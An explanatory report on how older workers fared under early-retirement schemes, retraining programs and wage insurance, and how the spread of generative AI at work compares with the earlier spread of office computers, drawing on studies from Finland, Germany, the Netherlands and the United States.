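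Dutch industry pension schemes paid early pensions from the age of 55, and the tax system favored them until 2006. Ferrari, Kabátek and Morris (2022) explain in *Longer careers* that firms valued retirements so much because dismissing a permanent employee was extremely difficult, while contracts ended automatically at the state pension age. Waiting for people to reach that age was one of the few ways firms could reduce their workforce.

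They tested this on a later reform that raised the state pension age in steps, from 65 years and three months to 66 years and four months, using monthly records of people born between 1950 and 1953 who worked for small and medium-sized firms. Each step of three or four months kept these people at work for about 1.6 months longer on average. Their firms reduced hiring by about half a month's normal amount. Firms that were already shrinking also cut the hours of these workers' colleagues, which suggests they had been counting on the retirements to get smaller.

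### Finland's "unemployment tunnel"

These schemes and new technology can both lead older workers to retire early, and Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues (2022) measured how much each contributes in *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*. Finns call their version of the bridge the unemployment tunnel. Someone who loses a job at 59 can draw unemployment benefits for 500 weekdays, or almost two years. Anyone who has reached 61 by the time those run out can keep drawing benefits until an old-age pension starts, which can be as late as 65. Employment offices have been lenient about requiring people in the tunnel to look for work.

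The study covers private-sector employees aged 50 to 64 from 2007 to 2017, with 3.1 million yearly observations. Each occupation has a score for its risk of automation. The government raised the age of entry to the tunnel from 57 to 58 in 2012 and to 59 in 2015, so 57- and 58-year-olds could use it in some years but not in others. Comparing those years separates the effect of the tunnel from the effect of age.

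At 57 or 58, about 5.1 percent of people who could not yet use the tunnel left work each year. Adding the estimated effects to that figure gives the approximate yearly chance of leaving work:

| | Average automation risk | Automation risk one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tunnel | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Access to the tunnel | 6.9% | 9.1% |

A standard deviation measures spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one worker in six is in an occupation at least one standard deviation above the average.

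Working in a more vulnerable occupation alone adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of leaving, and access to the tunnel alone adds about 1.8. If these effects were only additive, the bottom right figure would be 7.8 percent. It is 1.3 points higher because the combination has an additional effect. Together, a vulnerable occupation and access to the tunnel raise the chance of leaving by almost 80 percent.

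Among high-risk workers with access to the tunnel, nearly three quarters of the extra exits were into unemployment, and most of the rest were onto disability benefits. Unemployment rose especially sharply when office clerks, assembly workers and others in routine occupations reached the tunnel. Graduates in riskier occupations also left more often, but access to the tunnel did not clearly increase that effect.

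Yashiro and colleagues don't observe whether employers installed new technology. Jobs with a high automation-risk score may also be dull, tiring or badly paid, and people might be glad to leave them at 58 for those reasons. Controlling for education, sex, marital status and region lowered the effect of automation risk from 1.3 points to 0.9 but barely changed its combined effect with the tunnel, so the estimate of the combined effect is firmer than the estimate for technology alone.

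### Hardship spared or careers cut short

The case for early-retirement schemes is strongest for people whose jobs were going to end anyway. An American who lost a job at 62 had less than a one-in-three chance of working again within two years, so paying him to keep looking would mostly have prolonged a search that was likely to fail. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) estimated in *Job Displacement and Mortality* that losing a job in middle age could shorten life by 1.0 to 1.5 years, but found little effect on people who lost one near retirement age. Pensions would be a natural explanation for the difference, but the study did not test this.

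Yashiro and colleagues argue instead that the tunnel ended careers that would otherwise have continued. They cite an earlier Finnish estimate that raising the age of entry from 55 to 57 in 2005 added seven months of work per person between the ages of 54 and 63, a large gain for a two-year change. If only people with no chance of a job had used the tunnel, raising the entry age would not have added any work.

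In their simulation, with entry to the tunnel at 57, workers in high-risk occupations would be 16 percentage points less likely than those in low-risk ones to still be working at 63. Abolishing the tunnel would cut that gap to 10 points, almost entirely because more of the high-risk group would keep working. They assume that the tunnel has the same effect at every age up to 64, which they acknowledge is uncertain.

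So the second view explains more of what happened in Finland, but the first explains the 10-point gap that remains. Those people would leave work early even without the tunnel, and closing it would make them poorer. Some would find another way to leave work. Among 58-year-olds who could not use the tunnel, higher automation risk raised the share moving onto disability benefits each year by about half a percentage point, from an average of only 1.4 percent.

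It is clearer who paid. A firm that let a 59-year-old go saved her salary, while unemployment insurance and later the pension system supported her. In an American five-plus-five offer, the extra pension usually came out of the company's pension fund instead of that year's payroll. Either way, the manager who decided that losing her was cheaper than retraining her did not see the full cost. The Finnish government announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the extended unemployment benefit by 2025.

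### What firms lost when experienced people left

Employers who shed older staff presumably expected to modernize faster without them. Klemm tested this using a German pension reform. From July 1, 2014, people with at least 45 years of pension contributions could retire at 63 on a full pension, up to 29 months earlier than before. The government had announced the details only in January, so firms had little time to prepare. Klemm compared 654 firms by how many of their employees happened to be the right age to benefit.

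For each additional percentage point of its working time over two years that the reform put at risk, a firm had a capital stock (buildings, machines and computers) about 0.8 percent smaller by 2016 and was 1.7 percentage points more likely to cancel a planned innovation in 2014. Its employees were also 4.2 points less likely to report, in surveys covering 2016 to 2020, that new technology had arrived at their workplace. Revenue started to fall about two years after the reform.

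Klemm's explanation is that long-serving employees know things nobody has written down, such as which old database feeds the monthly accounts and what breaks if someone changes it. A firm needs that knowledge to install the new system as well as to run the old one. The timing fits, because investment fell in the first year, before total employment or revenue did. Firms also kept hiring, so they were not simply short of people.

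The effect on new technology is surprisingly large for the loss of about one worker in a hundred, so I trust its direction more than its size. The sample also includes only firms that stayed in business and kept investing throughout. More importantly for American early-retirement offers, capital fell in firms with up to about 60 employees, but larger ones showed no clear decline. A big company that planned its own offer could arrange for people to pass on what they knew before leaving. The small firms in Klemm's study could not, and neither could a big company whose offer was accepted by far more people than it expected.

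### Computers, recessions and pension rules

Hudomiet and Willis's estimates for the United States suggest that computers would explain roughly one in nine to one in seven exits in occupations with a skills gap of 10 points, and a smaller share where the gap was smaller.

The Finnish figures are close to that. Among 57- and 58-year-olds in a high-risk occupation with access to the tunnel, 9.1 percent left each year. Technology alone accounts for about a tenth of those exits, the tunnel alone for about a fifth, and the extra effect of the two together for about a seventh. The remaining 56 percent or so would have happened in an average occupation without the tunnel. The match with the American figures is partly luck, because a 10-point skills gap and one standard deviation of automation risk are both arbitrary units of comparison.

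The effects of recessions are harder to separate from those of computerization. Chan and Stevens (1999), in *Employment and Retirement Following a Late Career Job Loss*, point out that Americans aged 55 to 64 had the lowest rate of job loss of any age group in the early 1980s and the highest by the recession of the early 1990s. Those were also the years when the computer skills gap was widest in skilled office work, so the rise in job loss could reflect the recession, the skills gap or the large corporate cutbacks of the time.

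Losing a job cost workers more in a weak economy. Jacobson and colleagues found that people displaced around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in 1982 and 1983, lost $700 more per quarter in the long run than those displaced around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5 percent. But they estimated that the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia.

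Pension age affected when people stopped working more than computers did in any estimate. In Chan and Stevens's working paper, a typical man of 55 who had never lost his job had a 0.5 percent chance of leaving work in a given month. At 62, when Social Security was available, the chance was 1.8 percent.

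## Whether retraining worked for older workers

A 57-year-old clerk whose job disappears or changes can in principle retrain. Employers train staff on new systems, and since the early 1960s the US government has paid for courses for people who have lost their jobs. Researchers know much more about the public courses, because colleges and government offices keep records of everyone who enrolled or applied, while outsiders rarely see how a firm decides whom to train.

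### Training from the current employer

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2003) point out in *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* that American firms invest much less in the skills of middle-aged and older employees than in those of younger ones. They presume that firms expect a smaller return from training older workers. By the payback formula, older workers also have less to gain, so employers, workers or both may be choosing less training.

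The pension reforms covered earlier suggest that how much older workers train depends on both them and their employers. Italians who had to work longer trained more, and employer sponsorship did not explain the increase, so they seem to have wanted the training themselves. But Dutch men took more courses only in large organizations, so wanting to train was probably not enough if the employer had little to offer. AARP, a large American nonprofit for older adults, reports that more older workers are interested in AI training than receive it, which also puts some of the responsibility on employers.

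It is harder to tell whether training kept people employed, because employers may train the workers they already plan to keep. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks over 55 in two offices and plans to close one of them. It trains only the 40 clerks in the office it is keeping. Five years later, 30 of those 40 (75 percent) still work for the insurer, compared with 15 of the other 60 (25 percent). That gap could appear even if the course taught the clerks nothing. Workers' choices add to the problem, since a clerk who plans to retire next spring will probably turn the course down.

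To find out whether retraining saved clerks' jobs, someone would need to assign places on the course by lottery, or by some other method unrelated to the firm's or the worker's plans. Data on more clerks wouldn't help, because the firm's plans would affect all of them. Researchers also can't simply subtract the effect of those plans, because the firm may have kept an office only because its staff could learn the new system, in which case the training did save their jobs.

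### Community college after a layoff

The most detailed evidence on retraining after job loss comes from Washington State. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005), in *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers*, found that older workers were less likely than younger ones to take college courses, but those who did gained about as much in quarterly earnings. Their 2003 working paper gives the details.

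The study matched the records of 25 community colleges to 14 years of quarterly earnings for more than 65,000 people who had lost jobs in the first half of the 1990s after at least three years with the same employer. About 15 percent completed at least one course around the time they lost their job. "Older" means 35 or over, and the older students averaged 43 or 44, so the study is less informative about people in their late fifties than its title suggests.

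Even within this group, enrollment fell steadily with age. In a companion article, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan compare men with similar schooling, earnings and past jobs. Compared with men aged 55 to 60, men aged 20 to 24 were 23 percentage points more likely to enroll, and men aged 35 to 39 were 6 points more likely. Older men who enrolled were about as likely as younger ones to finish a course. Most people studied little. Older men who completed any courses earned an average of 27 credits, where a full academic year is 45.

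To estimate what the courses were worth, Jacobson and colleagues compared each student's earnings before and after college with those of displaced workers who didn't study. They allowed every worker to have a different level and trend of earnings, and allowed the damage from losing a job to vary with age, industry, years of service and region. A year's worth of credits had the following effects on people aged 35 or over:

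| One academic year of | Men's quarterly earnings | Women's quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mix of courses | +$400 (7%) | +$430 (10%) |
| Technical courses | +$550 (10%) | +$830 (21%) |
| Other courses | +3 to 5% | +3 to 5% |

Technical courses include science and mathematics, health occupations, the trades and technical job training. Women gained more from them but took fewer. About a third of women's credits were technical, compared with somewhat more than half of men's. Jacobson and colleagues hesitate to conclude that colleges should steer everyone toward technical subjects, because some students may not have been prepared for them.

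Students earned less than similar non-students at first, but they earned more within about a year of leaving college, and the gain was still growing when the data ended. A study that stopped after one year would have made the courses look like a failure.

### What the course cost a student near retirement

Tuition was a small part of the cost to the student. The college spent about $8,000 a year per student, and the student paid about a fifth of that. But an older man taking a full load of courses earned about $4,100 less per quarter while he studied, or about $12,350 over the academic year. Jacobson and colleagues put his total cost, including what he paid the college, at $14,150.

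The table below applies their estimates for men to different lengths of remaining career. It leaves out interest, taxes and the slow first year, all of which would lower the totals.

| Years of work left after the course | Usual mix (+$1,600 a year) | Technical courses (+$2,200 a year) | Other courses (about +$800 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8,000 | $11,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $16,000 | $22,000 | $8,000 |
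| 22 | $35,200 | $48,400 | $17,600 |

Jacobson and colleagues assumed that their older students would work for another 22 years, which they say is probably too long. Every kind of course earns back the $14,150 over that period. But someone who starts a one-year course at 57 and plans to stop working at 65 has seven years of work left afterward. In that time, technical courses would bring in about $15,400, barely more than the cost, and the usual mix of courses would leave the student about $3,000 short.

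The answer changes if he had no job to give up. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that people whose job search was going badly may have enrolled because they had nothing better to do. The $12,350 would then reflect their trouble finding work, and the course itself would have cost them only about $1,800. Even the small gain from nontechnical courses would cover that in five years.

The return to society, which also counts public spending on the college, depends just as heavily on whether the lost earnings were a real cost of studying. For older men it is 1.4 percent a year if all of the lost earnings were a real cost, and as much as 11 percent if none were. For older women the lowest estimate is about 4 percent. If half of the lost earnings were a real cost, a year of technical courses returned about 8 percent for older men, and a year of other courses lost money.

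Retraining makes most sense for an older worker when jobs are scarce, because she gives up the least pay while she trains. But that is also when she is least likely to find a job that uses her new skill. The Washington study provides little evidence on this, because it left out anyone who went more than two years without earnings or college courses. When Jacobson and colleagues included these people, the estimated gains were smaller, especially for nontechnical courses. They doubted that so many people had stopped earning, since the records miss anyone who became self-employed or moved to another state. But some had surely retired, and leaving them out is a serious flaw in a study of older workers.

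Jacobson and colleagues' estimates also failed a test they had set themselves. A course can't affect what someone earned before taking it, so the number of credits a worker later completed should not have predicted earlier earnings, but it did. People who went on to study a lot had earned more than expected before they lost their jobs and less than expected just afterward. If that unusually large drop was permanent, the study understates the benefit of college, because these workers started from further behind. If the drop was partly temporary, some of their pay would have recovered anyway, and the study wrongly counts that recovery as a benefit of college. The researchers think an overestimate is no more likely than an underestimate. They tried more elaborate adjustments for the earnings lost through job loss, and the results barely changed.

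Finally, the gains went to people who chose to retrain. Only about 11 percent of displaced men aged 35 or over completed a course, and they presumably expected to benefit. A larger subsidy would attract people who expect to benefit less, and Jacobson and colleagues warn that the net gain from training them could be negative.

### Short courses and help with job search

Most public programs offered much less training than a year of college. Jacobson and colleagues calculate how much training it would take to fully restore the pay of a worker who loses a $30,000 job and then earns $25,000. If training returns 7 percent a year, about the same as ordinary schooling, regaining $5,000 a year takes an investment of $5,000/0.07, or a little over $70,000. Two years of college might cost that much, counting the earnings given up. A typical program spent about a tenth as much or less. Jacobson and colleagues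 conclude that a $3,000 course might reasonably raise pay by 2 or 3 percent, and that policymakers shouldn't be disappointed when it does.

Some short programs appeared to do far better. In the 1980s the Labor Department funded trials for displaced workers, and two of them assigned places at random. In Buffalo, New York, the offer of a place raised average earnings by 65 percent in the first six months after the program. In Texas, an offer raised women's earnings by about 34 percent and men's by about 8 percent, though only the women's gain was statistically significant. About half of the Texas participants were between 35 and 54.

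These trials avoid the selection problem, but they mostly didn't test training. Only 18 percent of the Buffalo participants had classroom training as their main activity, and the rest mainly got help looking for work. In Texas, 62 percent of the men and half of the women got only job-search help. The follow-up periods were also short, so a program that got people into work three months sooner could look very effective without changing what they earned later.

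An economist who reviewed the trials in 1990 concluded that job-search help worked about as well as retraining and cost much less. Later results were less consistent. In one trial, job-search help raised earnings by about 10 percent in Washington, DC, but had no effect in Florida.

Many displaced workers might not enroll even if they knew what training was available. In a large randomized trial in 1996, researchers mailed information about training to people with recent work experience, and the mailing made no difference to how many enrolled. The trial wasn't aimed at displaced workers, but it suggests that mailing out information is unlikely to close the age gap in enrollment.

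### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program that ran from 1962 to 2022, offered more to people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. It paid for retraining and, if they trained, extended their unemployment benefits for up to three years. Between 2009 and 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 workers, or roughly $27,000 each.

A group of laid-off workers, or someone acting for them, had to petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether trade had caused the layoff. This often called for judgment, because the same factory might have lost orders to imports and bought labor-saving machines in the same year. The department assigned cases to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more petitions than others, so two similar groups of workers could get different decisions. To measure the program's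 effect, Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared the later earnings of such groups, which is close to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery.

Hyman estimates that workers got benefits worth $2.70 for every dollar the program cost the government, after savings and extra taxes. That is a good return for adult training, which often yields modest benefits for its cost. But the estimate covers the whole program, which gave approved workers longer unemployment benefits as well as courses.

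Older workers may have gained less than this average. A 2018 review by the economist David Card and colleagues found that training, job-search help and similar programs have weaker effects on older workers, but the Washington study found similar gains for older and younger students. Both findings can be right if the older people who choose to enroll in college are unusually likely to benefit.

A clerk who lost her job only because of new software did not qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which 29 House Democrats introduced on March 4, would reauthorize the program but leave her in much the same position unless trade had also played a part. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a Senate proposal from July, would pay for individual training accounts and limited transition aid. It would use labor market indicators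 to decide who qualifies, so workers would not have to prove that AI was the main cause of their job loss. That rule matters because an investigator would find it even harder to tell whether AI or a weak economy caused a layoff than to tell whether imports or machines did.

### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

From 2002, Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered some older workers wage insurance as an alternative to training. Under the permanent version, which began in 2009, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could claim half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years, without having to train. The usual maximum was $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000.

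Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would get half of the $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year, which over two years adds up to the $10,000 maximum. The 57-year-old clerk in the previous section would get the same if her pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000. She stood to lose $88,000 by age 65 even if she found work within a year, so the insurance would replace about a ninth of her loss.

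The payments can also change how people look for work. If w₀ is the old wage and w is the new one, a worker with wage insurance receives

w + ½(w₀ − w), when w is below w₀

so a $30,000 offer is worth $35,000 to the clerk for as long as the payments last. She has more reason to accept it, and more reason to look for offers in the first place. The payments end two years after she starts work or runs out of ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever comes first, so waiting too long uses up the insurance.

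### What happened at the age of 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers laid off just after turning 50, who could claim it, with slightly younger colleagues, who could not. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. The researchers matched the program's petitions to census records of employment and pay for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

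But another rule also changes at 50. American disability benefits become easier to get, which leads some people to stop working. To allow for this, Hyman and colleagues repeated the comparison among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. The jumps at age 50, two years after people lost their jobs, were:

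| | Share with a job | Earnings as a share of old pay |
|---|---|---|
| Petition approved | +8.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Petition denied | −7.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Estimated effect of wage insurance | +16.5 points | +14.1 points |

About half of the estimated effect therefore comes from the drop among denied workers, so it matters whether the disability rules caused that drop. Hyman and colleagues tested this at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment fell among workers with approved petitions too, by about as much as it had at 50 among those denied, which supports the adjustment. Even without the adjustment, the effect in the top row is large.

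Wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. By then, people eligible for the insurance had earned $18,260 (27 percent) more than those who weren't, not counting the insurance payments. Other reasonable choices of sample gave gains of about $12,000 to $22,000.

The extra earnings came mostly from returning to work sooner. Over four years, people who could claim wage insurance spent almost four fewer months without a job than people who could not. But about 80 percent of both groups found work within four years, so wage insurance did not clearly reduce the clerk's biggest risk, that she would never work again.

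On average, people who could claim wage insurance found jobs that paid no less than those of people who couldn't, and at similar kinds of firms, though critics had worried that they would settle for worse jobs. Hyman and colleagues' explanation is that offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. People with wage insurance will accept lower pay in any given month, but they are choosing from the better offers that come early. The study found no sign that the payments helped people move from declining industries to growing ones, which supporters had hoped they would.

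### Whether wage insurance would pay for itself elsewhere

The payments cost the government about $2,970 per eligible worker, counting the many who never claimed, plus about $150 in administration. The government gained about $10,800 per eligible worker from higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, so it came out ahead by about $7,700 per eligible worker.

Slightly over half of that saving came from unemployment benefits, which Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for unusually long. Ordinary displaced workers usually get 26 weeks of benefits, so the government would save less if they returned to work early. On Hyman and colleagues' central estimates, the extra tax alone would still about cover the cost. Their model of job search also suggests that wage insurance would shorten time out of work by almost as much for workers with ordinary benefits.

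The effects of a national program are less clear. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims qualified for this one, and employers didn't know which applicants qualified. If millions did, employers might offer lower pay, knowing that the government would make up half the difference. Insured workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have found. Hyman and colleagues say that their calculation does not cover these effects.

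The results also describe people who were about 50, many of whom had worked in manufacturing. The effect didn't differ clearly by sex, race or education, which is some reason to expect it to carry over to office workers. Age is a bigger concern, because a 60-year-old has fewer years to benefit from returning early and can claim Social Security instead at 62. A comparison at age 50 doesn't show how she would respond.

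Wage insurance has worked less well where the rules made it hard to claim. A Canadian trial paid a more generous 75 percent of the gap between old and new wages but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. Germany offered people over 50 half of the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job. Few took part, and the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. In the American program, more than 40 percent of eligible people who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded many people. The early American version had such a deadline, and few people claimed.

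### Advice on AI training

Governments and employers now face similar choices about AI, but so far there is more advice than evidence on how to help older workers. *AI and Older Workers*, a report by the Urban Institute, a research organization, with AARP, recommends more training by employers, continued investment in older workers' digital and AI skills, and paid time for them to experiment with AI tools, according to an early 2026 summary in the trade publication BenefitsPRO. The obstacles it lists include stereotypes about older workers, uneven access to training and badly designed tools.

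In its account of the report, AARP goes further and says that older workers "possess the very skills most essential for the effective use of AI," such as judgment and critical thinking. The research behind this claim consists of interviews with business leaders, AI experts and people who run workplace training. Interviews can show what employers say they want, but not whether older workers who took an AI course kept their jobs longer or earned more than those who didn't.

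Some of the advice still fits the older evidence. In Washington State, lost earnings made up most of the cost of a year's study for older men who had a job to give up. Paid practice time would shift that cost from the worker to her employer, who also has only a few years to recover it. Employers may therefore be least willing to offer paid practice to the people the advice is meant to help.

Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reviews Trade Adjustment Assistance with AI in mind and advises governments to combine compensation with help in adjusting. The American wage insurance results support compensation better than most training studies support help in adjusting.

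The choice of course could matter as much as the amount of training. In Washington State, technical courses raised older women's pay by about four times as much as other courses did, but two thirds of the credits women took were in other subjects. An adviser in the 1990s could have pointed a displaced clerk toward health care or the trades. An adviser today would have less information for choosing a course, because the Urban Institute and AARP found that trainers often don't know which AI skills employers want.

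## How generative AI differs from the office computer for an older worker

The older office workers who lost pay or left early because of computers had chosen their occupations long before the computer arrived. It took time to learn, younger colleagues took it up first, and it replaced clerical work that followed fixed rules. These workers' experience helps predict the effects of generative AI only where the same conditions hold, and several have changed.

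### How fast the tool reached the office

In the late 1990s, more than fifteen years after IBM launched its PC, about half of American workers aged 55 to 64 and three fifths of younger ones used a computer at work. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to generative AI, came out in late 2022. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that by February 2026, half of employed Americans were using AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, based on a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees.

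By that count, AI spread about as far in a little over three years as computers did in fifteen or more. But the count includes people who use AI only a few times a year. The August figures in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are 53 percent for use at least a few times a year, 32 percent for at least a few times a week, and 16 percent for daily use.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, made a closer comparison by counting from the first mass-market version of each technology. In late 2024, 27 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI for work in the previous week. They found that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC had at the same stage, and faster than the PC or the internet when they included use at home.

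Figures for employers vary more. According to TechInformed, a Federal Reserve staff note compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These can all be true because a few large firms employ many people, and workers can use chatbots their employers didn't buy.

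AI seems sudden to workers who also lived through computerization, which matters because sudden technical change hastened retirement in Bartel and Sicherman's study. For *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi interviewed 21 professionals in India, aged 47 to 71, between January and March 2025. Most had left their main careers for consulting, freelance or other work before full retirement. One journalist said his paper used to bring in new applications from time to time with "no urgency." This time things were "being pushed blazing fast," and managers sent older staff to workshops without telling them why.

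Nayak and colleagues chose people who had already used AI tools for about two years, so the interviews can't show how many older workers failed to keep up.

Most of the change from generative AI is probably still to come. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026 about the tasks they used AI for. More than 20 percent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent did in only one out of six.

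### Careers chosen before the tool existed

An American who is 58 in 2026 finished high school around 1986 with no warning of chatbots, just as someone born in 1931 had no warning of spreadsheets. But people who chose an occupation in 2015 had no warning of chatbots either. In the 1990s, by contrast, people in their twenties had an edge because they had used computers at school. The equivalent group today is people who have started work since about 2023, after using chatbots as students. That group is still small but grows every year.

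Today's older workers have also been through one change of tools already. The same 58-year-old was 13 when the PC appeared and 29 in 1997. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, argue that most older workers now have basic computer skills and could easily become proficient with AI. They don't test this, but another reason to believe it is that many of the people who couldn't get on with computers have left office work, and those who remain have shown that they can learn a new system.

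Pizzinelli and Tavares also compared generations of American men who lived through earlier changes. Men born between 1935 and 1944 were 36 to 45 in 1980. Over the next twenty years, the share of this group's jobs in manufacturing fell by more than 7 percentage points, and the share in lower-paid industries rose by about 9. For men born in the next decade, the manufacturing share fell by only 3 points, and some of the movement was into better-paid industries. Men born between 1955 and 1964 moved mostly from low-paid industries to high-paid ones.

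The generation that did worst was in mid-career when the change began and lived with the results for twenty years. Pizzinelli and Tavares conclude that the most vulnerable people today may be prime-age workers in jobs that AI disrupts, because they would live with a loss for longer than someone about to retire. Young men usually move into better-paid work as they age, though, so part of the difference between the generations would have appeared without any new technology. The figures also leave out men who stopped working.

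### Cheaper to learn, but never finished

A chatbot takes requests in ordinary sentences, whereas using an early PC meant learning to type or memorizing commands. In the payback formula, the cost of learning is lower, but the skill goes out of date faster. A clerk who spends $300 worth of time learning to use a chatbot and becomes $1,000 more productive this year comes out ahead even if she retires in December.

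Nayak and colleagues found that their participants could start using generative AI in small steps, on the job. They contrast this with earlier research on computers, which found that a steep learning curve held older workers back. A lawyer who had spent her career advising Indian companies began taking American clients, and when one of them mentioned a form she didn't know, she asked ChatGPT to explain it.

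Bick and colleagues tested whether learning to use AI is largely a one-time effort. Among workers who used it for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. That is 9 percent of the 4.7 tasks an average worker performs. Keen people may both start earlier and use AI for more tasks, so the researchers also looked at workers whose other tasks were ones that AI users tend to favor.

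Suppose two office workers both schedule meetings. One also writes reports, a task for which AI is popular, and the other also handles deliveries. If the report writer is more likely to use AI for scheduling too, she probably carried the skill over. Within the same broad occupation, workers who used AI for 10 percentage points more of their other tasks were about 5.5 percentage points more likely to use it for any given task. The estimate assumes that people keen on AI don't seek out jobs with AI-friendly tasks, though some surely do.

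If skill with generative AI carries over from one task to another, the time and effort an older worker puts into learning it can help her with much of her job, while a worker who never starts falls behind on many tasks at once.

The skill also needs renewing. Bick and colleagues cite a 2026 study that repeated the standard method of scoring which tasks AI can help with, but with newer models, and got notably different scores. One of Nayak and colleagues' participants, a linguist working as a voice-over artist, compared her narration with that of three AI voice generators to see what she could still do better. She found the software weak on pauses and emphasis, so she now improves synthetic voices for clients who want something quick and cheap. She will have to repeat the comparison as the software improves.

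An architect moving into teaching told the researchers she had no "protocol" for learning the AI skills she was supposed to teach. Formal help is still rare. In AARP's surveys of American workers aged 50 and over, the share who had taken AI training at work rose from 7 percent to 10 percent from one survey to the next.

### Who uses AI at each age

Older people use AI less, but the size of the gap depends on whom the survey counts. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don't use chatbots* (2026) covers all adults, including those without jobs, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers people who use AI at work. The last row gives the computer figures for comparison.

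| Survey | Measure | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | 61% (ages 30–49) | 42% (ages 50–64) |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Used AI daily last week | 26% (ages 18–49) | 20% (50 and over) |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Used AI for writing | 34% (ages 18–49) | 29% (50 and over) |
| Belbase and Chen, late 1990s | Used a computer at work | 60.8% (ages 25–54) | 49.0% (ages 55–64) |

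Pew also found that 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over, but most people over 65 have retired. The Census Bureau found no difference by age in using AI to search for information or technical help. The age gaps it did find probably understate those in the whole workforce, because they exclude people who never use AI at work, and those people are likely to be disproportionately older.

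Hudomiet and Willis measured the knowledge gap for computers by comparing people in the same job, which none of these figures does. Bick and colleagues come closer by looking at individual tasks. The task a worker was doing explained 11.2 percent of the variation in whether she used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised that to only 12.7 percent, while allowing for differences between individual workers raised it to 44 percent.

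Age could still matter, because the share of variation explained is a poor guide to the size of a gap between groups. Suppose three in ten workers are older, and 25 percent of them use AI for some task, compared with 35 percent of the rest. That 10-point gap would explain only about 1 percent of the variation. So the new figures are consistent with an age gap as wide as the one that Hudomiet and Willis linked to early exits around 1990. They also exclude workers over 64.

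### Which office work AI reaches

People use generative AI for much more than the routine tasks that computers took over. Bick and colleagues found the highest use in management, business, finance and computing, for tasks such as analyzing data, interpreting information and writing. Use was lowest in personal services and in work done by hand or face to face.

Researchers had expected clerical workers to be among the heaviest users of AI. They usually predict which occupations AI will affect with an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. It doesn't estimate whether the worker gains or loses. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations. The table compares the AI use predicted by one of the better scores with the use workers reported.

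| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks may have weaker technology skills, little incentive to experiment, and employers who restrict the use of confidential data. A less comforting possibility is that AI is doing some of the clerks' work without their using it, which the survey would miss because it covers only workers' own use. If a bank's chatbot answers a customer's question, the customer never reaches the teller, and the teller still counts as a non-user.

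Because few clerks use AI, few can be far behind their younger colleagues yet. If 17 percent of medical secretaries use AI, the knowledge gap among them can't be much above 0.2 and is probably far smaller. The gap in computer use also opened later among less skilled workers.

The 80 percent figure for chief executives is a reminder of what happened to secretaries in the 1980s, when managers began typing their own letters. Kemp reports that 21 percent of leaders who use AI say it has had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13 percent of employees who don't manage anyone. Office support workers were more likely than others to report little effect or a negative one. If managers gain the most from AI, they may again take on work they used to give to someone else.

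One participant in Nayak and colleagues' study, who ran an organization, used AI tools for promotional recordings and social media posts and saw no need to hire anyone for them. Another wrote banners and text messages for a marketing team. After his employer brought in an AI tool, his monthly workload fell from 1,000 pieces to 650, and he suspected that management was giving the rest to the software.

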